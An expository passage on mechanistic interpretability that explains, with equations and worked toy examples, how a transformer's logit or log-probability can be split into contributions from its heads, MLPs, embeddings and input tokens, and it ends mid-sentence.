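# Splitting a transformer's prediction into contributions from its components and input tokens

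## The residual stream and how a transformer turns it into token probabilities

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns every item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. For each position in the text, the model keeps a vector (a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers), and almost every part of the network works by adding its own vector to it. The final sum determines a score for each candidate next item, and these scores determine the probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum, which an analyst can write with one term for each part of the network.

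Interpretability researchers use sums of this kind to find which parts of a model, and which words of its prompt, contributed to a particular output. The arithmetic is short and almost entirely exact. Interpreting the terms takes more care, because most parts of the network compute their contributions from the output of earlier parts.

### From text to the residual stream

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words. In an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a typical tokenizer turns the name Ralph into one token when a space precedes it, but into "R" and "alph" when none does, as after an opening quotation mark. Predicting one word may therefore take two predictions, each with its own probability. Vocabularies are large, with 201,088 tokens in the one used by OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss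 models (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

The models considered here are decoder-only and autoregressive. The vector at each position can contain information only from that position and earlier ones, and the model uses it to predict the next token. To generate longer text, the model appends a token and runs again. By the chain rule of probability, the log-probability of the whole output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its successive tokens.

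For the last token of a prompt, the model first looks up the token's embedding, a vector learned in training. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes this sum as the start of the residual stream, the running total at that position. The gpt-oss models instead bring in position during the attention computation, without adding a position vector to the stream.

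The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel and moves information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Both blocks compute an output from the current stream and add it back. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the standard form of the update as $x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathcal{F}_l(x_l)$, where $\mathcal{F}_l$ is whatever the layer computes. Unrolling the update from the first layer to the last gives the residual stream equation:

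$$x_t^L = x_t^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{H} h_t^{l,i} + m_t^l\right)$$

Here $x_t^L$ is the final stream at position $t$, $x_t^0$ is the embedding, $h_t^{l,i}$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $l$, and $m_t^l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The formula leaves out the attention blocks' bias vectors, which would add further terms that don't depend on the input. Anything that writes to the stream counts as a component.

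GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a stream of 768 numbers. Its final stream is the sum of 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and 2 embeddings, which is 158 vectors, not counting biases. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers with 64 heads each and a stream of 2,880 numbers, so it has 2,304 head outputs and 36 MLP outputs.

### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention head at position $t$ uses separate matrices to determine how much to take from each source position $s$ and what to take. To determine the amounts, the head multiplies the stream at $t$ by a query matrix and the stream at every source position by a key matrix. The attention score for each pair of positions is the dot product of the resulting query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax (the function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights adding up to one) converts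 the scores into attention weights $A_{t,s}$.

For the content, the head multiplies the stream at each source position by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the resulting value vectors using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the stream:

$$h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V\, \hat{x}_s$$

The hat on $\hat{x}_s$ marks a normalised copy of the stream. A head with a large attention weight on a word may still add very little to the stream if the value and output matrices map that word's vector to a small vector.

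Most descriptions of the transformer stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix, because this runs faster. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same result can be written as a sum of separate head outputs by splitting the matrix into one block per head. This also works for the gpt-oss models, where groups of eight heads share their keys and values, because each head still has its own queries and its own block of the output matrix. These models also add a learned constant to the denominator of the attention softmax, so a head's weights can total less than one. OpenAI notes that this lets a head attend to nothing at all.

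The MLP multiplies the normalised stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix:

$$m_t = W_{out}\,\phi(W_{in}\hat{x}_t + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

Common choices for $\phi$ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU, a smooth variant. Each output of $\phi$ is the activation of one neuron, and each neuron adds its activation times its own column of $W_{out}$. An analyst can therefore split an MLP's term into one term per neuron. In gpt-oss, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the single MLP. The model selects four experts for each token and adds their weighted outputs, so an analyst can also split the term by expert.

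### Normalisation

The stream can grow as components add to it, so transformers rescale it before using it. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias $b$. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed doing without the mean:

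$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot g + b \qquad\quad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot g$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\text{RMS}(x)$ is the square root of the mean of the squared entries of $x$. When the entries average to zero, RMSNorm and LayerNorm divide by the same number. Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm on the tasks they tried and cut running time by 7% to 64%. The gpt-oss models use RMSNorm.

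Where normalisation is applied matters more for the sum than which formula it uses. GPT-2 and gpt-oss normalise a copy of the stream before each block and leave the stream itself alone, so the equation above holds as written. Earlier designs normalised the stream itself after every block, so each term is rescaled repeatedly as it passes through the layers.

### From the final stream to a probability

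After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_w$ with the normalised stream is the logit of $w$, its raw score. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use this to write the logit as one term for the embedding plus one for each attention block and each MLP. With the final RMSNorm included, and $c$ running over all the components, the formula is

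$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}(x_t^L)} \sum_{c} (g \odot u_w)\cdot c$$

LayerNorm subtracts from each component $c$ its own mean and adds a constant from its bias. Only the divisor depends on all the components together, so analysts usually hold it fixed at its value in the forward pass, the run of the model they are explaining.

A softmax over the whole vocabulary then gives the probabilities. The log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability and so never exceeds zero, is

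$$\log p(w) = \text{logit}_w - \log \sum_{v} e^{\text{logit}_v}$$

For example, suppose a toy model has a residual stream of two numbers, no normalisation and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The embedding is (1, 0), the only head writes (2, 1) and the only MLP writes (−1, 2), so the final stream is their sum, (2, 3). The unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for A and (0, 1) for B. The logit of A is 5, with 1 from the embedding, 3 from the head and 1 from the MLP. The logit of B is 3, with 0 from the embedding, 1 from the head and 2 from the MLP. The softmax gives A a probability of about 0.88 (a log-probability of about −0.13) and B a probability of about 0.12.

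### How researchers came to read the stream as a sum

Additive connections predate transformers, and Elhage and colleagues trace them to highway networks and LSTMs, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. People began using these additions to look inside language models around 2020. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens, which takes the stream after a middle layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as though the model ended there. This gives a provisional prediction for each layer, and in GPT-2 those predictions often get close to the final one well before the last layer.

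The logit lens decodes a partial sum of the terms in the residual stream equation. Elhage and colleagues went further by studying the individual terms, and they introduced the name "residual stream" and the description of it that later work adopted. They studied very small models, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and their equations mostly ignore biases and normalisation. They call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness.

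In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) derived a similar sum for BERT, which produces vectors for the words of a text instead of continuing it, and normalises the stream after every block. They grouped the contributions into four terms: input embedding, attention, feed-forward (their name for the MLPs) and biases. Each contribution is multiplied by the gains, and divided by the divisors, of every normalisation it passes through. The sum of the four terms matched the model's actual vectors to within $10^{-7}$. They measured each term's share of the total by taking its dot product with the total and dividing by the total's squared length, so that the four shares add to one. In BERT base, the input embedding's share fell to 0.045 by the last layer. Attention's average share never exceeded 0.3 at any layer, while the feed-forward share was at least 0.4 at most layers.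 Biases, which carry no information about the particular text, accounted for up to 23% of the output. Mickus and colleagues acknowledge that the feed-forward share may be larger partly because feed-forward outputs are added last in each layer and so pass through fewer rescalings.

The logit lens is less reliable than the sum it is based on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this partly to drift in how successive layers represent the same thing. The sum still holds for any weights, but an early component may write in a form that later layers use, so its dot product with an unembedding vector can be arithmetically correct but a poor guide to the component's function.

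Some newer models have several parallel residual streams instead of one. In the design from DeepSeek-AI's *mHC* (2025), which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopts, the model mixes the streams at every layer using matrices whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each sum to one. *Ablate and Rescue* warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The equation above does not apply unchanged to this design, but the layers still add their outputs, so a version of the sum should hold if one fixes the mixing matrices at their forward-pass values and multiplies each term by all the mixing matrices that come after it.

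### Why the terms depend on one another

An analyst can ask which components produced a prediction and which input tokens produced it. The logit formula fully accounts for the final addition, but it doesn't fully answer the first question, because each component computed its output from a stream that already held the outputs of earlier components.

Suppose the toy model's MLP has one neuron, whose activation equals the second entry of the stream when that entry is positive and zero otherwise. With the head in place, the second entry is 1, so the neuron's activation is 1 and the MLP writes (−1, 2) as before. Without the head, the stream reaching the MLP is (1, 0), so the activation is zero and the MLP writes nothing. Token B's logit falls from 3 to 0, although the head's own term was only 1. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the general case, again without normalisation,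 as $\text{logits} = W_U(a + R(a))$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, $a$ is the output of a head and $R$ is everything the model computes afterwards. The head's term in the sum is $W_U a$, its direct effect. Its total effect also includes its influence through $R$, so measuring the total effect requires rerunning the model.

In real models, most of a component's effect on the prediction can be indirect. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Potter" came after "Harry" earlier in the text, an induction head at a new "Harry" attends to "Potter" and raises its logit. It can find "Potter" because a head in an earlier layer has added to each position information about the preceding token, which the induction head uses in its keys. The earlier head may contribute almost nothing directly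 to the logit of "Potter", but the copying would not happen without it. Using one head's output in a later head's keys is called K-composition. The output can also feed a later head's queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition).

Terms can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what an earlier component wrote. Two large terms of opposite sign may therefore reflect only this clearing and have no bearing on the prediction.

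The same dependence arises sooner when attributing a prediction to input tokens. After the first layer, the stream at the position of "Harry" no longer represents only "Harry", because attention heads have added information from earlier positions. Ferrando and colleagues stress that a contribution from a middle-layer position is therefore not yet a contribution from the token at that position. Once the attention weights are known, attention is linear in the information it moves, so an analyst can trace the mixture back through it. MLPs are not linear. When Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map they could to each of BERT's feed-forward blocks, it left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained. To trace credit back through such a block to the tokens that fed it, an analyst must choose a rule for dividing the credit, because the architecture does not supply one.

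## Choosing the score to explain: logit, logit difference or log-probability

An analyst first has to choose which score to split, because a component can raise one score while lowering another. The predicted token's logit is the obvious candidate, since it is already a sum with one term per component. The difference between it and another token's logit is also such a sum. Probability and log-probability are usually closer to what people want explained, but the softmax used to compute them is nonlinear, so splitting either one requires a further convention.

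### Why a raw logit is hard to interpret

Suppose a component adds 1 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Its contribution to the predicted token's logit is 1, the same as that of a component that adds 1 to that logit alone. But the first component doesn't change any probability, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels.

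Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of three tokens with logits 1, 2 and 3. The third has a probability of 0.67, which stays the same whether a component adds 1 or 5 to all three logits. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use a similar example to criticize earlier work that related a neuron's effect on a token's probability to that token's logit alone. Adding (3, 1, 1, 1) to the logits (1, 2, 3, 4) gives the same probabilities as adding (6, 4, 4, 4), although the second vector adds twice as much to the first token's logit.

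One remedy is to subtract from each contribution the component's average contribution across the vocabulary. Write $z_{k,v}$ for what term $k$ adds to the logit of token $v$, with the final normalisation scale held at its forward-pass value. The centred contribution to token $w$ is

$$z_{k,w} - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} z_{k,v}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Subtracting the vocabulary-average unembedding vector from $u_w$ before taking dot products gives the same result. The component that adds 1 everywhere now scores zero. The centred contributions still add up exactly, to the token's logit minus the mean logit. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start their attribution method from this centred vector, and explain that it makes a component's credit measure how much the component raises the token's probability.

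That is only roughly true. If a component adds (0, 0, 3, 2) to the earlier logits (1, 2, 3, 4), its centred contribution to the fourth token is positive, at 2 − 1.25 = 0.75, but the token's probability falls from 0.64 to 0.49 because the component raises a close competitor even more. The plain average counts every token equally, although nearly all the tokens in a vocabulary of 200,000 have a negligible probability of coming next.

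### Explaining one token against another

The other remedy is to take the logit difference between the predicted token $w$ and a foil $f$. The softmax's normalising term is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

$$\text{logit}_w - \text{logit}_f = \log p(w) - \log p(f) = \log\frac{p(w)}{p(f)}$$

*Forbidden Facts* (2023) describes logit differences as log-probability differences "in disguise". A term of 1 in the logit difference therefore multiplies the odds of $w$ over $f$ by $e$, about 2.7, regardless of the other terms or the order in which they are added.

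The idea of explaining a choice against an alternative, or foil, comes from philosophy. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applies it to language models, citing the philosopher Peter Lipton. In its example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the most credit to the last word, "from", which explains why an "-ing" form follows but does little to explain why that form is "barking". The credit goes to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

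Yin and Neubig adapted gradient and erasure methods to compare a target token with a foil. For erasure, they zero out one input token, measure how far the target's score falls, and subtract the fall in the foil's score. Ferrando and colleagues apply the same subtraction to additive terms, defining an input token's contribution to a logit difference as its contribution to the target's logit minus its contribution to the foil's. In one of their examples, where GPT-2 must choose between "has" and "have", this gives credit to "report", the noun that the verb has to agree with.

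Changing the foil, the token whose logit is subtracted, can change the sign of a component's contribution to the logit difference. In the toy model of the previous section, the embedding, head and MLP contribute 1, 3 and 1 to token A's logit, and 0, 1 and 2 to token B's. They contribute 1, 2 and −1 to the logit of a third token C, whose unembedding vector is (1, 0). The MLP therefore contributes 1 − 2 = −1 to the logit difference when the foil is B, and 1 − (−1) = 2 when it is C.

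| Score | Embedding | Head | MLP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A against B | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| A against C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The MLP supports A against C and opposes it against B, although it writes the same vector in both cases. In a real model, the layers that matter most can also change with the foil. Yu examined why a 16-layer model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The attention blocks of layers 12 to 15 did most to separate "Paris" from "London", and their useful vectors came from the position of "France". When the foil was "Bordeaux", which is also in France but is not its capital, the useful upper-layer components were the MLPs of layers 11 to 13.

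Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical, to test whether contrastive explanations identify the right evidence. For "Many teenagers were helping themselves", with "herself" as the foil, the evidence should be "teenagers". In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally agreed with the right evidence better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word.

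The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Their accuracy was 64.0% with one gradient method and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With erasure it was 63.1%, and with contrastive erasure 64.6%. Yin and Neubig report both gains from contrastive explanations over ordinary ones as statistically significant, but they are under two percentage points. The students' opinions differed much more, with ordinary erasure explanations called useful 46.5% of the time and contrastive ones 64.9%.

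An analyst doesn't need to try every token as a foil, because one foil may represent a group of similar ones. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the explanations they produced, and linguistically similar foils often ended up in the same group. With "he" as the target, for example, female pronouns formed one group. Comparing the target with a foil from another group answers a different question.

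*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that a logit difference can grow because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls. Reporting the two logit contributions alongside their difference shows which happened.

Centring is also a contrast, because the centred contribution equals the equally weighted average of the term's contributions to the logit difference over every possible foil. It is a reasonable default when the analyst has no particular foil in mind, provided they remember how unlikely most of those foils are.

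### Probability and log-probability

Log-probability and probability both take every competing token into account, weighted by the probability the model assigns it. Probability is easier to understand but harder to attribute, because the effect of a given change in logits depends on their starting values. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

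Probability can also hide some effects. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, observes that logits can reveal that a component lowers an answer's score, while the answer's probability may be close to zero with or without that effect. The paper uses both measures because probabilities show whether a change was specific to the answer or affected the whole vocabulary.

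The choice of score can change where a model appears to store knowledge. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by copying MLP outputs from one run of the model into another. The MLPs at the last token of the fact's subject had a stronger effect when measured by probability than by logit difference.

Log-probability behaves better when the probability is small, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 increases it as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, but it changes little when the probability is already near 1. *Forbidden Facts* gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which takes a large change in the logits but adds only 0.01 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) to the log-probability. The paper prefers log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise by about 9.2 over the same interval. Log-odds are a logit difference in which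 all the other tokens together form the foil. But with more than two tokens in the vocabulary, they don't split exactly into a sum over components either.

### Why contributions to log-probability do not add up

For example, a model might have two components and a vocabulary of two tokens. Each component adds 2 to the target token's logit, and the other token's logit is 0. With both components present, the target's logit is 4 and its log-probability is −0.018. Removing either component lowers the logit to 2 and the log-probability to −0.127, a loss of 0.109 nats. Removing both makes the two logits equal and lowers the log-probability to −0.693, a loss of 0.675 nats.

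Removing either component alone lowers the log-probability by 0.109. These two losses sum to 0.218, less than a third of the loss from removing both, because each component is nearly redundant while the other remains. Their contributions to the logit difference, 2 each, do add up to the total of 4.

The error can also go the other way. If one component adds 2 and the other subtracts 2, removing the first lowers the log-probability by 1.434 nats and removing the second raises it by 0.566. These changes sum to a loss of 0.868 nats, but removing both components changes nothing. So no correction factor can turn the effects of separate removals into a proper division of the log-probability.

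Some researchers accept scores that don't add up, some add the terms in a fixed order, and others use gradients or averages.

### Removing one term at a time

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, define ΔLP as the fall in a token's log-probability when one additive term is subtracted from the logits. They applied it to a decomposition with one term per input token, but the definition works for any additive term, including a head or an MLP. With $z$ for the full vector of logits and $z_k$ for the vector that term $k$ adds to it,

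$$\Delta\text{LP}_k(w) = \log p(w; z) - \log p(w; z - z_k) = z_{k,w} + \log\sum_v p(v)\,e^{-z_{k,v}}$$

where $p(v)$ is the model's actual probability for token $v$. The right-hand form, which follows from the definition of the softmax, shows that ΔLP depends on what the term adds to every token in the vocabulary. A term that adds 1 everywhere gets 1 from the first part and −1 from the second, so no centring is necessary. Oh and Schuler use logarithms to base 2, in which the 0.109 nats of the example become 0.157 bits.

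ΔLP is computed without a second run of the model, so it captures only the direct effect of a head or an MLP. *NEAT* (2025) uses a similar-looking measure as one of its baselines, the change in the top token's log-probability when one neuron is ablated. That measure can also include indirect effects if the later layers recompute their outputs after the ablation.

ΔLP is negative when removing the term makes the token more likely. Oh and Schuler found negative values much less common than positive ones and could not easily interpret them. When a context word consisted of several tokens, they subtracted all of its terms at once and measured one ΔLP, rather than adding separate values. This is the right procedure for any group of terms.

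### Following the prediction from layer to layer

Another response is to put the terms back one after another, in the order in which the model computes them. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, apply the logit lens after each block, which gives the target a provisional probability at every stage. A block's contribution is the provisional probability after it minus the one before it. When one adds the contributions, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel:

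$$P_{\text{final}} = P_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\Delta P^{(l)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta P^{(l)}_{\text{MLP}}\right) + \Delta P_{\text{LayerNorm}}$$

The sum would be exact for any way of reading the intermediate stream, however bad, so its exactness is no evidence that the provisional probabilities mean anything. These probabilities also share the logit lens's weakness in early layers. The last term exists because Lu and colleagues read the intermediate streams without normalising them. Normalising at each stage would remove the term and spread its effect over the blocks.

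Dividing a block's contribution among its heads takes another convention. Lu and colleagues give each head a share proportional to the exponential of what it adds to the target token's logit. They don't make shares proportional to the logit contributions themselves because such shares become unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. But exponentials are always positive, so every head's share has the same sign as the block's total. If a block raises the probability by 0.10 and its two heads contribute 3 and −1 to the logit, the first gets 0.098 and the second gets 0.002, even though the second lowered the logit. Lu and colleagues then divide each head's share among parts of the input in proportion to that head's attention weights.

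They built this to detect hallucinations, meaning statements in an answer that are inconsistent with the retrieved documents it is based on. For each generated token, they record the contributions of seven sources: the user's query, the retrieved text, the answer so far, the current token, the MLPs, the embedding and the final LayerNorm. They average each source's contributions within each of 18 parts of speech and train a classifier on the resulting 126 numbers.

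The classifier did well on most models. On the RAGTruth dataset with Mistral-7B, it reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.870, compared with 0.800 for the best competitor. With Qwen3-8B it scored 0.601 against 0.549, although in that case another language model had supplied the hallucination labels. Its lead was less clear with Llama3-8B, where a competitor was slightly better on one of three measures. On the Dolly dataset with Llama2-7B, it scored 0.753, below an earlier method's 0.783.

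These results show that the numbers contain information about hallucination. They are weaker evidence that each number measures its source's real share in the prediction, since a classifier can use any consistent pattern. For example, a large LayerNorm contribution to numerals was a sign of hallucination in Llama2-7B but a sign against it in Llama2-13B.

Yu and Ananiadou use log-probability in place of probability. Their score, log-probability increase, is

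$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the stream just before the block and $v$ is what the block, or one neuron in it, writes. For whole blocks the scores telescope, and they add up exactly to the final log-probability minus the one read from the embedding. For neurons they don't, because each neuron is tested against the same $x$ without the others in its block.

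Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score that is at least approximately additive, so that the scores of individual neurons sum to roughly the scores of their MLP blocks. In Llama-7B, the MLP block scores total 1.74 for prompts whose answer is a language, while the neuron scores total 2.5. For countries the totals are 2.90 and 3.6, and for months 3.05 and 2.8. The approximation is therefore fair in some cases and about 40% off in the worst. The totals also hide a lot of cancellation between positive and negative scores. For languages, the positive neuron scores alone add up to 77.4.

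They prefer log-probability because probability favours late layers. They moved in 60 equal steps from the embedding to the final stream and measured the target's probability at each step. On average, log-probability rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps, whereas probability rose mostly in the last 20. Scoring by probability therefore gives a neuron more credit for writing the same vector in a later layer. In Llama-7B, probability increase selected neurons only from layers 23 to 31, while log-probability increase selected them from layers 17 to 31.

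To compare the scores, Yu and Ananiadou used each one to choose ten MLP neurons per prompt, set those neurons to zero and reran the model. In Llama-7B, the correct token's average probability was 21.5% before any neurons were zeroed. It fell to 9.2% with log-probability increase, 10.0% with probability increase and 10.8% with a score that projects the neuron's output alone, much as direct logit attribution does. Choosing neurons by activation size, which ignores the unembedding vectors, did not lower it. Using the unembedding vectors in some form evidently matters far more than which of the other three scores is used.

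### Linearising, and averaging over orders

A gradient gives additive scores immediately. Near the actual logits, a small change in them alters $\log p(w)$ by

$$\sum_k\left(z_{k,w} - \sum_v p(v)\,z_{k,v}\right)$$

if $z_k$ now stands for the small change due to term $k$. Applying the formula to the full terms gives each one a score, which is its contribution to the logit difference averaged over all foils in proportion to their probability. It resembles centring, but with the weight on tokens that the model actually considers likely.

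The linear scores can be added, but their sum is wrong when the terms are large. In the two-component example, each component gets 0.036, for a total of 0.072 instead of 0.675. A term's linear score can never exceed its ΔLP, because log-probability is a concave function of the logits. Oh and Schuler raise the related objection that gradients of log-probability approach zero as the predicted token's probability approaches 1, so they understate the importance of every input to a confident prediction.

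Gradients remain attractive because they take little computation. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output's probability to approximate the effect of setting that neuron to zero. Measuring this effect directly would require running the model once for every neuron, which would take far too much computation when there are millions of them.

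*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) reduces the error of the linear approximation by using integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as a neuron's activation increases from zero to its actual value. Since only that neuron's activation changes, the integral equals the change in probability from removing that neuron alone. This makes each neuron's score more accurate, but the scores of different neurons again don't sum to their joint effect.

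The contributions do sum to the total if all the terms grow from zero together. They also do if one adds the terms in every possible order and averages each term's increments, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. In the example, both methods give each component 0.3375, for an exact total of 0.675.

The two methods disagree when the components are unequal. If one component adds 3 to the logit and the other adds 1, averaging over orders gives them 0.470 and 0.205, while growing them together gives 0.506 and 0.169. Both pairs sum to 0.675, so the total gives no reason to prefer either. Averaging over every order quickly becomes impractical because $n$ terms have $n!$ orders. With GPT-2 Small's 158 terms, an analyst would have to sample orders.

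The table applies each method to the original example of two components that add 2 each.

| Method | First component | Second component | Sum | Is the sum exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes, in any order |
| ΔLP | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.218 | No |
| Layer by layer | 0.566 | 0.109 | 0.675 | Yes, but the shares depend on the order |
| Gradient at the full logits | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.072 | No |
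| Average over orders | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 0.675 | Yes, given a starting point |
| Growing all terms together | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | 0.675 | Yes, given a path and a starting point |

The last four rows and ΔLP concern log-probability. The layer-by-layer row assumes that the first component writes before the second. Reversing their order would swap their scores, even though both write the same amount and their order does not affect the final sum.

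### Which score suits which question

To explain why a model wrote one word and not another, such as "has" and not "have", the logit difference is the best choice. Its terms can be added in any order, relate directly to the odds between the two words, and don't shrink as the model becomes confident. Choosing the foil, the word to compare with the target, takes the most judgement. It should be a word that the model might plausibly have written and that differs from the target in the respect one wants explained.

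Often there is no natural foil, as when a model produces a name or a date from thousands of possibilities. ΔLP then measures how much a single term mattered relative to all the other possible tokens, which makes it suitable for ranking terms or comparing chosen groups. ΔLP values don't add up, so they are a poor way to assign percentages of a prediction to terms. Centred logits add up and are simpler to compute, so they make a good first pass, but concluding that a component raised the token's probability also requires checking its effect on the most likely competing tokens.

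Layer-by-layer scores show at what depth the prediction took shape. To divide the log-probability among terms with no particular order, such as heads in the same layer, it is easier to defend averaging each term's contribution over the orders in which the terms could be added, though this takes more computation. Log-probability also extends to longer outputs, since by the chain rule the log-probabilities of successive tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, add up to that of the whole output.

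Raw logits are still worth keeping alongside the chosen score. All the other scores are computed from them, and they show whether a component raised the target token's logit, lowered those of competing tokens or shifted all the logits together.

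## Splitting a logit by component

Direct logit attribution is the standard way to split a logit or a logit difference by component. It takes the dot product of what each component writes to the residual stream with a token's unembedding vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines this the same way for a head, an MLP and a single neuron. The final normalisation and the biases complicate the calculation a little and are easy to mishandle, though most such mistakes are easy to detect.

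### The procedure

For a given prompt and target token, the steps are:

1. Run the model once and save every vector that a component adds to the stream at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Save the divisor that the final normalisation used in the same run.
2. Multiply the target's unembedding vector, entry by entry, by the gain of the final normalisation. The result is the target direction. For a logit difference, subtract the foil's unembedding vector before multiplying.
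3. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract from each saved vector the mean of its own entries. RMSNorm doesn't need this step.
4. Take the dot product of each saved vector with the target direction, and divide it by the saved divisor.
5. Add the constants that enter after the stream: the final LayerNorm's bias, projected onto the original unembedding vector, and the unembedding bias if the model has one.
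6. Add up all the terms and check that the total equals the logit the model produced.

For a single target token $w$, this amounts to

$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_c \frac{(c-\bar{c})\cdot(g\odot u_w)}{\sigma} + b\cdot u_w + b_{U,w}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the mean of the entries of component $c$, $\sigma$ is the saved divisor, $g$ and $b$ are the final gain and bias, and $b_{U,w}$ is the unembedding bias for the token. With RMSNorm, $\bar{c}$ and $b$ drop out and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the final stream.

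Multiplying the gain into the unembedding vector is called folding it in. This doesn't change the result, because scaling the entries of either vector by the gain gives the same dot product. An attention block's output includes its bias vector, but the outputs of its individual heads do not, so an analyst who splits the block into heads must add the bias as a separate term. The same applies when splitting an MLP into neurons.

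### What freezing the scale does

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that holding the divisor $\sigma$ at its saved value turns normalisation into a linear function with the same output as before. One can therefore apply it to each component separately, and the resulting sum is exact for that run. The sum doesn't show what the logit would have been without one of the components, because the divisor would then have been different.

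For example, take a model with a stream of two numbers, a final RMSNorm with a gain of 1, and a target token whose unembedding vector is (1, 1). The embedding is (1, 0), a head writes (2, 1) and an MLP writes (0, 3). The final stream is (3, 4), and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}$, or about 3.536.

| Component | Writes | Dot product with (1, 1) | Contribution, scale frozen | Fall in the logit if deleted, scale recomputed |
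|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.283 | 0.083 |
| Head | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.849 | 0.191 |
| MLP | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.849 | 0.191 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 7 | 1.980 | |

The frozen contributions add up to the logit, apart from rounding. But deleting the MLP's vector from the final stream lowers the logit by only 0.191, less than a quarter of the MLP's contribution. The deletion leaves a stream of (3, 1), whose root mean square is 2.236, so the model divides the other two terms by a smaller number. Their sum rises from 1.131 to 1.789, which offsets most of the MLP's lost contribution.

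RMSNorm discards the length of the stream, so the logit depends only on the stream's direction. In this example the logit is at most 2, which it reaches when the stream points along (1, 1). The stream (3, 4) is close to that direction and (3, 1) is not very far from it, so the deletion has little effect.

If $a_c$ is a component's frozen contribution, $L$ is the sum of all of them, and $\sigma'$ is the divisor after the deletion, then the fall in the logit is

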